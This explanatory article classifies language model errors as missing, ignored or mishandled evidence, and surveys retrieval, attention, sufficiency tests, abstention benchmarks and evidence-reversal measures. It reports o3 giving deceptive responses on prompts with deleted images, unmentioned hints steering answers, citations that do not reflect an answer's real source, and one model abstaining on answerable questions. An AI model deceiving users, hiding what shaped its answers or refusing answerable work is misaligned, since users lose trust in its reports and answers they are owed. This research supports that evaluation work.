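# Missing, Ignored and Mishandled Evidence in Language Model Errors

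## How evidence reaches an answer, and where it can be lost

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots, search assistants and coding tools run on such models, and their answers are sometimes wrong. The model may never have received the information it needed, may have received it but answered without using it, or may have used it and drawn the wrong conclusion. Researchers try to tell these cases apart because they need different fixes. For example, a better search engine doesn't help a model that misreads the search results. Evidence here means any information that bears on the right answer, whether it is in a document, a database or the model itself.

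### From source to answer

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Everything it receives for one answer (instructions, question, documents, the results of any tools) makes up its context, and the context window is the largest number of tokens it can take in at once. A mechanism called attention determines how much each earlier token contributes to the next step. For each token, the model scores the earlier tokens and turns the scores into weights that add up to one. It does this many times in parallel, in units called heads, and repeats the process in each layer.

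Besides the context, a model can draw on evidence that training has stored in its weights (the numbers that training adjusts, which are distinct from attention weights). This parametric knowledge lets it answer many questions without a document, but does not normally include last week's news or a particular tenant's lease. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) fills that gap. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) describes RAG as coupling a retriever, which picks out relevant documents, with a generator, typically a language model, which writes an answer from them and often adds citations.

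In the simplest form of RAG, the search runs once, before the model starts writing. An agent instead works in a loop. The model writes a search query or a command, other software runs it and adds the result to the context, and the model then produces its next step. The evidence an agent finds therefore depends on how well it has reasoned so far.

"Retrieval" refers to two different things in this field, and either can fail while the other works. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) note in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* that work on long inputs uses the word for a model's ability to attend to and recite text already in the context, while in RAG it usually refers to a search engine.

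In a constructed example, a tenant who has given no notice asks an assistant in mid-February whether she may move out in March. Clause 4 of her lease requires three months' written notice. Clause 21, many pages later, reads: "Clause 4 does not bind a tenant who leaves before 30 June." She may therefore leave in March. Several steps have to succeed for the assistant to reach that answer from clause 21.

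| Step | What has to happen with clause 21 | Kind of error if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The stored lease includes the page with the clause | Missing evidence |
| Search | The query covers exceptions as well as notice periods | Missing evidence |
| Finding | The search engine returns the clause, although the word "notice" does not occur in it | Missing evidence |
| Entry | The clause survives any limit on how much text goes into the context | Missing evidence |
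| Location | The model picks the clause out from everything around it | Ignored evidence |
| Interpretation | The model takes "before 30 June" to cover March | Mishandled evidence |
| Combination | The model lets clause 21 override clause 4 | Mishandled evidence |
| Answer | The conclusion comes out as "yes" | Mishandled evidence |

The table omits some of the ways the later steps can fail. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, lists cases where a model selects only some of the passages it needs, selects a distractor, or identifies the right evidence but converts it into the wrong form of answer.

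### Three errors with the same wording

Suppose the assistant replies: "No. The lease requires three months' notice, so you cannot leave in March."

One way to get there is through missing evidence. The search engine looked for "notice", returned the page with clause 4, and passed over clause 21. The model then answered correctly from what it had. (Whether a context holds enough to settle the question is something that researchers can test separately.)

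The same reply can come from ignored evidence. This time the entire lease was in the context, but clause 21 had no influence on the answer. The model would have been exactly as likely to answer "no" without it.

The evidence may instead have been mishandled. Both clauses were in the context and both affected the result, but the model read "before 30 June" in clause 21 as "after 30 June". An exception that starts in July suggests that there is none in March, so the misread clause made "no" more likely than clause 4 alone would have. Deleting clause 21 would again leave the printed reply unchanged and alter only the probabilities. For example, with invented figures, the probability of "no" might fall from 0.97 to 0.90. Anyone who compared only the printed replies would wrongly conclude that the model had ignored the clause.

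The wording does not even show that the model used the lease, since a model could produce the same sentence from a general association between tenancies and notice periods. Van Dort and Heuss observe that a model can write identical text whether it took the information from a document or made it up from memory. Xia warns that even a correct answer may come entirely from parametric knowledge rather than the supplied passages.

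Missing and ignored evidence count as evidence-gathering failures, and mishandled evidence counts as an inference failure. Engineers often draw the line earlier, between missing and ignored evidence. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D discuss an insurance assistant that wrongly reports that a policy covers damage from a burst water heater. If the exclusion clause never reached the context, they call the error a retrieval failure, and the remedy lies in the document collection or the search. If the clause was there and the model contradicted it, they call the error a generation failure, and the remedy lies in the model or its instructions. This is a sensible way to decide which team should fix the error, but it groups a clause that had no influence with a clause that the model misread, and those two may need different repairs.

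### A precedent in medicine

Medicine has long divided errors in a similar way. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber et al., 2005) examined 100 diagnostic errors found through autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. It divides physicians' cognitive errors into faulty knowledge, faulty data gathering and faulty synthesis. Faulty synthesis was the most common of the three, and the most common single cause was premature closure, in which the physician settles on a diagnosis and stops considering reasonable alternatives.

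The diagnostic errors rarely had one cause. Seven of the 100 cases involved no fault, and in the other 93 the researchers counted 548 contributing factors, an average of 5.9 per case. *Diagnostic Error in Acute Care* (2010), a review in a Pennsylvania patient-safety journal, reports that 46% of the cases combined cognitive causes with causes in the surrounding system, such as poor communication. There is no obvious reason to expect language model errors to be simpler. A search may miss one relevant clause while the model misreads another, and labeling that answer with a single cause would leave out one of the two failures.

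One of these causes can also lead to another. Braun, Zwaan and colleagues (2017), in *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, gave 88 students eight simulated cases on a platform that logged which test results each student opened. One case, an inflammation of the heart muscle, could be solved only with the heart ultrasound. Of the 28 students who got it wrong, 19 had missed an important piece of information, while the other nine had opened everything they needed. Gaps in knowledge or reasoning can themselves cause students to miss information. Some skipped a test because they did not know they needed it, and others because they were not considering any diagnosis for which it would matter. Similarly, an agent may leave clause 21 out of its context through poor inference, because it concluded early on that clause 4 settled the matter and never searched for exceptions.

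*Misdiagnosis of obstetrical cases and the clinical and cost consequences to patients*, a study of obstetric care in the Philippines, draws the medical distinction closest to the one between gathering evidence and making inferences from it. Its "exploratory" errors are failures to gather the necessary information, and its "synthesis" errors are failures to draw the right conclusion from information already gathered. Its example of a synthesis error is a provider who sees that a patient is pale but does not order a blood test, and this bad inference also leaves the provider with too little evidence.

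### What it means to say that a model "attended to" a passage

Ignored evidence is the hardest kind to establish, because it requires showing that a passage in the context had no effect on the answer. People often say that the model did not attend to the passage. They may mean that the passage received little attention weight, that it had no causal influence on the answer, or that the model could not repeat it or did not mention it. Only the second meaning defines ignored evidence, and the other two are imperfect signs of it.

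Attention weight is a share of a fixed total. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, expresses the weight on the evidence, here called $w$, as

$$w = \frac{\exp(s_E)}{\exp(s_E) + \sum_i \exp(s_i)}$$

Here $s_E$ is the evidence's score, and the sum runs over the scores $s_i$ of all the other tokens. If we treat clause 21 as a single token with a score of 5, among a thousand unrelated tokens that each score −3, it gets about 75% of the weight. If one similar clause also scores 5, as clause 4 well might, clause 21's share falls to about 43%.

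This share helps predict errors. Liu tested five small models over 126,473 trials in which they had to find a stated code in a longer text. A measure based on $w$ explained between 35% and 58% of the variation in how far the right answer's probability fell, but only 2% to 10% in texts without a contradictory statement. Liu did not test the effect of changing the attention, and so calls the result predictive rather than causal.

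When researchers have looked for causes, they have often found that the attention a token receives doesn't match its influence on the answer. Models attend heavily to the first token of almost any input, a pattern known as an "attention sink", which Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) examine in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that this token can receive 20% to 50% of the total attention even when it is a meaningless start marker, because the weights must add up to one and any surplus must be assigned to some token.

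The reverse also occurs. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) describes a model trained on a number theory problem. Its inputs include values attached to prime numbers. The researchers swapped internal values at one position at a time and measured the effect on the output. The position for the prime 31 had the largest effect but received almost no attention. The position for 11 was among the two that received the most attention but was not in the top ten for effect.

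In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) raised the attention weight on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16% to 24%. They saw no effect in two models, possible harm in a third, and mixed results that roughly cancelled out in a fourth. A change in attention therefore need not change the output in the expected direction. The experiment does not show that extra weight on clause 21 would be useless, because the models were small and the chosen words carry little content.

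Heavy attention also doesn't imply good use. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase* (2026) reports tests in which a user states a false belief and then asks whether they hold it. In all ten models, the false claim received more attention on average when the model answered wrongly, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (2026) finds that words which distort an answer tend to attract extra attention, but that suppressing the words with the most attention was a poor remedy. To find the harmful words, the researchers had to remove words one at a time and observe the output. Much of the work on tracing which passages influenced an answer relies on interventions of this kind.

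A model that can repeat a passage may still fail to use it. Du and colleagues placed up to 30,000 tokens of irrelevant text between the evidence and the question in 1,000 multiple-choice problems. One 2024 model recited 970 of the problems exactly when asked, but in a separate run it was 24.2% less accurate at solving them than it was without the added text. Similarly, the assistant might quote clause 21 perfectly on request and still tell the tenant that she cannot leave. A model can even hold the right answer internally and give a wrong one. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier trained on the model's final internal state picked out the correct value in 73.9% of the trials that the model had answered wrongly, about 37 times the rate expected by chance.

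Citations raise the same difficulty. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) distinguishes a correct citation, where the document supports the statement, from a faithful one, where the statement causally depends on the document. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested how easily a citation can fail to reflect the source of a claim. A model answered questions from five passages and cited one passage per sentence. The researchers then copied four words of its answer into a passage it had not cited and ran it again. On two of the four question sets, the citation moved to the altered passage for about one claim in seven; on the others, the rates were 9.1% and 2.9%. The passage that supported the claim was in the context both times. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker but cited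 the plot summary of a Batman cartoon.

Evidence can also shape an answer that never mentions it, as the misread clause 21 did. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 models exam questions with misleading hints and collected 10,506 wrong answers that matched the hint. In 55.4% of them, the hint appeared in the model's preliminary reasoning but not in the answer shown to the user, and in 11.8% it appeared in neither. Young detected mentions by searching for keywords, which would miss a paraphrase and could count a word used for another reason. Some answers may also have matched the hint by coincidence, so the 11.8% is only a rough guide to how often a hint influences an answer without being mentioned in either place.

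## Testing whether the context contained enough to answer

When an assistant gives a wrong answer from a set of documents, it makes sense to check first whether the documents could have supported the right one. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed a method for this check in *Sufficient Context*, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025. They label each question's context as sufficient or insufficient, then count how often models answer correctly, answer wrongly or abstain in each group. A model abstains when it withholds a definite answer, for example by replying "I don't know" or asking for the missing information.

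### A definition that needs no reference answer

Joren and colleagues call a context $C$ sufficient for a question $Q$ if and only if some answer $A'$ is plausible given the information in $C$. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) illustrates this with a question about which laboratory's Room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage that places the room at CERN is sufficient, whether or not the story is true. A passage explaining that error 404 means a server cannot find a page is highly relevant but insufficient, because it doesn't mention a laboratory.

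The answer may require combining several facts, but the context must contain all of them. For example, "Bob's mother was born in New York" does not establish where Bob was born. If the context allows more than one answer, it must also include enough information to choose between them. "Ali lives in Paris" could refer to Paris in France or Texas, but a further sentence about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille settles it.

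The sufficiency test requires only that the context support some answer, whereas older checks, known as entailment checks, determine whether it supports a particular answer. Developers can therefore run the sufficiency test without knowing the right answer, including in a live system, where no answer key exists. Mistakes in a benchmark's answer key also do not affect the label.

A context can pass this test and still lead to a wrong answer. Suppose the assistant receives only clause 4 of the tenant's lease. The clause supports a definite reply ("no, you must give three months' notice"), so a rater could reasonably call the context sufficient even though clause 21 is missing. The test finds gaps that leave a question open, but it can overlook a missing exception to a rule that seems to settle the question. This limitation is serious for leases, insurance policies and medical guidelines, which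 contain many exceptions.

### How accurate the automated rater is

Labeling thousands of contexts by hand would be slow, so Joren and colleagues used a language model. They prompted it to list the smaller questions it would have to settle, including hidden assumptions and any arithmetic, then answer them and output 1 if the context was sufficient or 0 if it was insufficient.

To test the rater, people labeled 115 question-context pairs. The researchers made these hard, often by including passages that mentioned the right person or place without settling the question. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human labels 93% of the time with one worked example in its prompt and 87% without it. Searching the context for the reference answer gave 81% agreement, but that method needs an answer key. With only 115 cases, the rater's accuracy with the worked example could plausibly be from about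 87% to 96% on similar material.

### How models answered with and without enough evidence

The main experiments used three public question sets. FreshQA contains questions about facts that change over time, along with web pages chosen by people. HotpotQA and MuSiQue include many questions that require facts from several passages. The rater found sufficient context for 77.4% of the FreshQA questions but for fewer than half of those in the other two sets. A model may therefore score poorly on HotpotQA or MuSiQue because the passages lack the information it needs, even if it reads them correctly.

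Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 67% to 89% of questions correctly when the context was sufficient, depending on the model and question set. When it was insufficient, they still answered 33% to 61% correctly. Joren and colleagues fully break down the results for the 115 human-labeled cases, about 55% of which had sufficient context.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Sufficient: abstained | Sufficient: wrong | Insufficient: correct | Insufficient: abstained | Insufficient: wrong |
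|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

The split depends heavily on the model, as the counts behind these percentages show. Both models received the same passages, but GPT-4o gave 16 wrong answers, eight of them from insufficient context, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave 21, of which 19 came from insufficient context. An engineer who tested only one model would blame the search engine for almost all the errors if that model was Claude, but for only half if it was GPT-4o.

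All of these models date from 2024, so the rates are a poor guide to how current models behave. Later studies have mostly tested related abilities with other methods, and their results are mixed.

Even when the context was sufficient, a model that read the source document correctly sometimes got no credit because the reference answer conflicted with the document. In other cases the model failed to combine the facts or do the arithmetic. Joren and colleagues found the source of the error hard to determine in a substantial number of cases. The sufficiency label can't separate ignored evidence from mishandled evidence. Telling them apart takes further experiments, such as giving the model only the passages it needs.

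### Right answers from too little evidence, and avoidable wrong ones

Joren and colleagues think that parametric knowledge explains most of the correct answers from insufficient context, since the models could answer many of the same questions with no documents at all. But some correct answers remained after they set those questions aside. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right. It may also guess the intended meaning of an ambiguous question. In other cases, the context supplies part of the answer and the model's parametric knowledge supplies the rest. One question was about the role that an actress in a certain film had played in a television series. The passages named the film's actresses but not their television roles, so the roles had to come from the model's parametric knowledge. A few cases were mistakes by the rater or by the model that graded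 the answers.

A wrong answer from insufficient context can come from faulty inference as well as missing evidence. The passage about error 404 visibly names no laboratory, so a model that names the wrong one has drawn a conclusion the passage doesn't support, when it could have abstained. The assistant that received only clause 4 of the lease had no sign that anything was missing, and its "no" was a reasonable inference from that clause.

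Whether a model should have abstained also depends on how good its guesses are. On the human-labeled cases with insufficient context, GPT-4o gave a definite answer 20 times and was right 12 times, while Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 26 times and was right five times. Guessing was defensible for GPT-4o if wrong answers did little harm, but it was a bad choice for Gemini.

Adding documents seems to make models more likely to guess rather than abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and on 52% with them. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no context and 66.1% with insufficient context. That comparison probably overstates the effect, because the first figure covers all the questions, while the second covers only those for which the search found too little information, and these may be harder.

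### Selective answering

A system could abstain whenever the rater finds the context insufficient, but it would then lose all the correct answers that models give anyway. Joren and colleagues instead combine the sufficiency label with the model's confidence in its own answer. They fit a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to estimate the probability that an answer is wrong:

$$P(\text{wrong}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bs + cp)}}$$

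Here $s$ is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if not, $p$ is the model's estimate of the chance that its answer is correct, and past answers determine the numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$. The system abstains when the result exceeds a chosen limit. A hospital might set a low limit and accept getting fewer answers, while a brainstorming tool might set a high one.

The researchers compared this method with one that used confidence alone, with both answering the same share of questions. This method raised accuracy on the answered questions by more than 10% for Gemma on HotpotQA at the strictest settings, and by more than 5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70% of the questions. For Gemma on MuSiQue, the fitted weight on the sufficiency label was zero, so the label added nothing. Gemma answered only 18.4% of those questions correctly, and its confidence already predicted most of the errors.

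Training a model to abstain worked less well. The researchers trained a small Mistral model on 2,000 examples, after replacing the answer in 400 of them with "I don't know". On MuSiQue, its abstentions then fell from 11.8% of cases to about 2%, and its wrong answers rose from 59.4% to about 75%.

### Context recall and faithfulness

Developers of RAG systems often diagnose errors with two other measures, which need a reference answer or a check of the model's claims:

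$$\text{context recall} = \frac{\text{claims in the reference answer that the context supports}}{\text{all claims in the reference answer}}$$

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\text{claims in the model's answer that the context supports}}{\text{all claims in the model's answer}}$$

Together, context recall and faithfulness give a simple rule for diagnosing a wrong answer. Low context recall suggests that the search failed, while high context recall with low faithfulness suggests that the model did. Darapaneni and colleagues draw roughly the same distinction between retrieval and generation failures. The rule works for the tenant when clause 21 never reaches the context, because the reference answer depends on that clause and its absence lowers context recall, but it works less well in other cases.

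| Context recall | Faithfulness | Usual diagnosis | A case it handles badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Search failure | The model reads a current page correctly, but the answer key is out of date |
| Low | Low | Search failure | The model invents an answer when it should have abstained |
| High | Low | Generation failure | The model uses the right figures but adds them up wrongly, and gets the same label as one that never used them |
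| High | High | No fault found | The model relies on clause 4 and overlooks clause 21 |

In the last row, the reply "The lease requires three months' notice, so you cannot leave in March" agrees with clause 4, so a check that looks only for a supporting passage will accept both claims. Only a check that also looks for contradicting passages will catch the error.

In an example from *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (2025), a user asked how much a company had raised in a large financing round in December 2018. The retrieved passages covered 2018 but not fundraising, and the model replied that the company had raised nothing. The reference answer was "Unable to answer", which contains no factual claim for context recall to count. The paper classes the error as an abstention failure and assigns it to the generation stage, whereas an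 engineer who treated the missing information as low recall would blame the search. The paper's approach seems better here, because the model treated a lack of information about fundraising as evidence that none had taken place.

Published error counts can depend on how a study classifies errors made when the needed evidence was missing. *Graph Topology Meets Energy-Driven Pathfinding* (2026) attributes 149 errors, 74.5% of those it examined, to retrieval because the search returned no document with the needed evidence. Some of those errors may also have been failures to abstain.

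Sometimes the developer's instructions are partly responsible. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) instructed a model to answer only from its context. Given true but off-topic passages, the model abstained in all 147 runs, although it answered 83.7% of the questions correctly with no documents and a different instruction. Asked what team Kaepernick played for, it replied "San Francisco 49ers" without documents and "Not enough information" with them. The rule correctly identifies a search failure here, but loosening the instruction would also have produced the right answer, while allowing answers that no document supports.

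### Whether models notice that evidence is missing

A model can only abstain correctly if it recognizes that something is missing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions had false premises or no known answer. The cases closest to missing evidence were math and science problems with everything before the final question deleted. The main score was the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. A small language model graded the responses and agreed with human graders 88% of the time.

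Larger models abstained hardly any better than smaller ones. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to reason at length with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that this training reduced abstention by 24% on average. Letting one of the reasoning models reason for longer improved its accuracy on answerable problems, but did not improve its abstention and sometimes made it worse. The models often invented the missing details, and in many cases they gave a definite final answer despite expressing doubt in their reasoning.

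This suggests that detecting a gap and acting on it are separate steps. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) therefore scores the two steps separately. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that changing the reward can help, so reasoning training does not seem to make the problem unavoidable.

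Knowing that something is missing is also easier than knowing what to ask for. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) tests models on problems that each lack exactly one necessary fact. In the simplest example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the question is how many she has now. The model should ask how many she had at the start. Models chose from a list of possible questions, which is easier than thinking of one.

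The best models chose correctly on more than 90% of the school math problems but on no more than about 50% of the logic and planning problems. Li and colleagues then looked only at problems that a model could solve once it had the missing fact. One Gemini model's accuracy on planning rose from 47.3% to 53.8%, and its accuracy on logic stayed at 37.4%. So the models often failed to identify the missing fact even when they could have used it correctly. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

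OpenAI tested a more obvious kind of gap by deleting the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave deceptive responses 87% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5 with reasoning turned on. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 on similar cases, removing important content from requests and rewarding the model for admitting that it could not do the task. The improvement was much smaller on AbstentionBench, where o3 abstained on 44% of unanswerable questions and GPT-5 on 53%.

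The gains on deleted images did not last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the failure rate rose from 34.3% for GPT-5.1 to 88.8% for GPT-5.2 on prompts with strict output requirements, such as replying only with an integer. OpenAI attributes this to the model prioritizing the format over abstaining. That can explain only part of the increase, because the rate also rose from 34.1% to 54% when the requirements were lenient. A developer who requires a bare number should therefore also give the model a way to report that the input is missing.

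Letting models answer that the evidence is insufficient seems to help, though some overuse the option. *EarthRecord* (2026) tested agents on questions about satellite images and let them answer "insufficient evidence" to any question. On the 12 questions where that was the right answer, ten models gave it in at least 30 of 36 runs, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in only five. GPT-6 Astra abstained in all 36, but also in 38.8% of its runs on answerable questions that required recognizing something in an image. Claude Opus 5.5 abstained in 35 of its 36 runs on the unanswerable questions and in only 4.2% of its runs on those answerable ones. Astra mostly abstained without viewing an image, so it lacked evidence because it had stopped looking too early.

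A model that abstains often may be generally cautious rather than sensitive to what is missing. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested this with multiple-choice questions on Arctic science, replacing the correct option with a wrong one. When the correct option was present, abstention rates across the eight models ranged from 0% to 63%. Removing it raised abstention by only about five percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant for two models.

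## Comparing answers when evidence is removed, isolated or reversed

To find out what a model did with its context, researchers change the evidence, run the model again and compare the answers. Checking whether the context was sufficient does not show this.

### Why a single run is not enough

*Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) gives a short proof that some comparison of this kind is necessary. For any trace of an agent's work on a dataset (its reasoning, tool calls and results) and any final answer, we can describe two agents that produce exactly that trace and answer on the original data, but only one of which changes its answer when the data change to support a different one. An evaluator that receives only the original run gets identical material from both agents, so it must score them identically, even if it also has the answer key.

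Suppose two assistants read the tenant's whole lease and give identical replies, quoting clause 21 and saying that she may leave in March. If we change the date in clause 21 from 30 June to 1 March, the exception no longer covers her. The first assistant then changes its answer to "no", but the second still answers "yes" because it gives that answer to almost every tenant who asks.

Running both assistants again on the unchanged lease would not help, because they behave identically on it. The proof shows only that a single run cannot establish for certain that an answer depended on the evidence. A run can still make this more or less likely. If an agent reports an unusual figure to four decimal places after analyzing a data file, it very probably used the file. The proof also does not cover methods that examine a model's internal states.

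### The same question under four conditions

Xia runs the same model on the same questions under four conditions, with the same instructions and scoring. With no evidence, the model receives only the question, which shows how much it can answer from parametric knowledge or by guessing. With full context, it receives the entire long input. With retrieved evidence, it receives a few passages that a search engine picked from that input. With oracle evidence, it receives only the passages annotators marked as necessary.

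Xia then calculates how much of the possible benefit from the evidence the model obtained:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{S_c - S_{no}}{S_{oracle} - S_{no}}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score under the condition of interest (full context or retrieved evidence), $S_{no}$ is the score with no evidence, and $S_{oracle}$ is the score with oracle evidence.

Suppose two models both score 0.60 with the full context and 0.80 with oracle evidence. The first scores 0.10 without evidence, so its recovered share is 0.50/0.70, or about 0.71. The second scores 0.50 without evidence, so its share is 0.10/0.30, or about 0.33. The models would tie on a benchmark that tested them only with the full context, although the second gained far less from the text.

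Xia applied the method to five open-weight models with 8 to 24 billion parameters, on one set of synthetic questions and two sets adapted from public benchmarks. The scores below measure word overlap between an answer and the reference answer, from 0 to 1. Each cell gives the lowest and highest score among the five models.

| Question set | No evidence | Full context | Retrieved evidence | Oracle evidence |
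|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 0.00–0.02 | 0.51–0.73 | 0.85–1.00 | 0.90–1.00 |
| HotpotQA | 0.24–0.35 | 0.65–0.74 | 0.55–0.59 | 0.76–0.83 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.19–0.31 | 0.47–0.63 | 0.36–0.41 | 0.73–0.80 |

On the synthetic questions, the models did much better with a few retrieved passages than with the full text. The full text contained the evidence, so missing evidence cannot explain the low scores with it. On the other two sets, the models did better with the full text. Those questions need several facts from different passages, and a search that returned the three best word matches often left one out. Better search narrowed the gap but did not close it. For one model on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a search that also compared meanings and returned 16 passages raised the score from 0.40 to 0.48, still below the 0.56 it reached with the full text.

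The models also scored less than perfectly with oracle evidence. Some of the errors were probably inference failures, since the models had the necessary passages and little else to distract them. But the scoring also penalizes correct answers that are worded differently, and the annotators may have left out some of the evidence needed.

The gap between full context and oracle evidence is harder to interpret because scores fall whether a long text causes the model to overlook a passage (ignored evidence) or to confuse it with a similar one (mishandled evidence). The scores also describe groups of questions rather than individual answers, and Xia does not treat them as proof that a particular passage caused a particular answer.

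### When the recovered share breaks down

The recovered share is meaningless when a model scores no better with oracle evidence than with none, because the denominator is then zero or negative. Xia calculates the share separately for groups of similar questions and excludes groups where this happens. For each of the three models in the main HotpotQA test, this excluded nine or ten of the 38 groups, all containing only comparison questions. One model averaged 0.74 on its excluded groups with no evidence and 0.70 with oracle evidence. The published shares therefore cover only the kinds of question on which the annotated passages helped.

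A very small positive denominator is also a problem. If a model scores 0.70 with no evidence, 0.72 with oracle evidence and 0.76 with the full context, the formula gives a share of 3. Xia limits reported shares to between 0 and 1. This stops such values from dominating an average but also hides them, so Xia also publishes the unlimited values.

A share above 1 is not necessarily a mistake, because annotators may leave useful information out of the oracle evidence, such as a neighboring sentence or an alternative name. On the synthetic questions, one model scored 0.98 with retrieved passages and 0.91 with oracle evidence, a share of 1.08.

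Oracle evidence can also make a question easier than the original task. If someone gives the assistant only clauses 4 and 21, the selection already suggests that they belong together, which the assistant would otherwise have had to work out. A high score with oracle evidence therefore does not prove that the model would have reasoned well enough if the search had worked.

The recovered share can also be negative. *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026) tested 14 larger models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on questions from recent theoretical papers. On average, they answered 55.9% correctly from the question alone, 62.9% with the relevant documents, and 51.2% with both the relevant documents and unhelpful ones on the same topic. With an expert's list of the necessary concepts instead of documents, they answered 75.4% correctly. If we treat that list as the oracle evidence, the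 recovered share for the full set of documents is (51.2 − 55.9)/(75.4 − 55.9), or about −0.24.

Twelve of the 14 models did worse with all the documents than with none. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 64.2% to 53.7%, while GPT-5.2 rose from 65.8% to 71.1%. The paper attributes the declines to models abandoning a workable line of reasoning from memory and then failing to build a new one from the documents. That may be right, but some of the errors could have a simpler explanation. The researchers shortened long inputs, by default to 30,000 characters, keeping the beginning and the end. Research papers are often longer than that, so some of the evidence may never have reached the models.

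Researchers can also use oracle evidence to follow up on individual failures. *MemTrace* (2026) did this for systems that give language models a long-term memory. A model given the annotated evidence directly answered 80% to 85% of the questions in every group, while the memory systems answered between 0% and 33.8%. *MemTrace* then supplied the evidence for the questions that each system had failed even though a simple search could find the evidence. It concludes that unreachable evidence does not cause most of the errors. However, the system's own search may have missed passages that a simple search could find, so some of these errors may still be cases of missing evidence in the sense used here.

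### Preserving, withdrawing and reversing the evidence

A model that answers correctly without evidence might still rely on evidence when given it. Comparing scores with and without evidence cannot rule this out. Zhang and Li therefore change what the evidence supports and check whether the answer changes with it.

They tested AI agents on questions from BAISBench, a biology data analysis benchmark. Each question is multiple choice and comes with measurements of gene activity in individual cells, which the agent analyzes by writing and running code. One question asks which gene identifies endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in the human hamstring tendon. The options are PDGFRB, TRDN, PECAM1 and PAX7, and the correct answer is PECAM1.

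For each question, Zhang and Li chose in advance a calculation that shows which option the data support. Here the calculation is the difference between a gene's average activity in endothelial cells and in all other cells. They then made three altered versions of the data and repeated the calculation on each.

- In the preserved version, they shuffled the order of cells and genes and renamed some labels. The data still support PECAM1.
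- In the withdrawn version, they deleted PECAM1, so the calculation can no longer settle the question.
- In the reversed version, they swapped the values of PECAM1 and PAX7, so the data now support PAX7.

The edits had to leave no other clues. During development, one agent found an old file name inside a compressed file and worked out that two files had been swapped. The researchers then passed every file, including the originals, through the same program to remove such traces.

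Deleting part of the evidence can reverse the supported answer instead of withdrawing the evidence. If someone deletes only clause 21 from the tenant's lease, the supported answer becomes a definite "no" because clause 4 remains. They would have to delete both clauses to withdraw the evidence.

Zhang and Li combine the tests into a measure called evidence-grounded accuracy (EGA):

$$\text{EGA} = \Pr\left[\,a(E)=c^{*}\ \text{and}\ \big(a(E_w)\neq a(E)\ \text{or flag}(E_w)\big)\ \text{and}\ a(E_r)=c'\,\right]$$

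Here $a$ is the agent's answer, and $E$, $E_w$ and $E_r$ are the original, withdrawn and reversed data. The correct answer is $c^{*}$, and $c'$ is the option that the reversed data support. The flag is the agent's explicit statement that the data do not support an answer. An agent gets credit only if it answers the original question correctly, reacts when the evidence is withdrawn and follows the evidence when it is reversed.

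The same runs also suggest how an agent reached each correct answer. The last column shows the 16 runs on the PECAM1 question, all of which were correct on the original data.

| Route | When the evidence is withdrawn | When the evidence is reversed | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derived | Changes the answer or flags the gap | Follows the new data | 3 |
| Eliminated | Keeps the answer without a flag | Follows the new data | 2 |
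| Recalled | Keeps the answer without a flag | Keeps the original answer | 11 |
| Reacts to withdrawal only | Changes the answer or flags the gap | Keeps the original answer | 0 |

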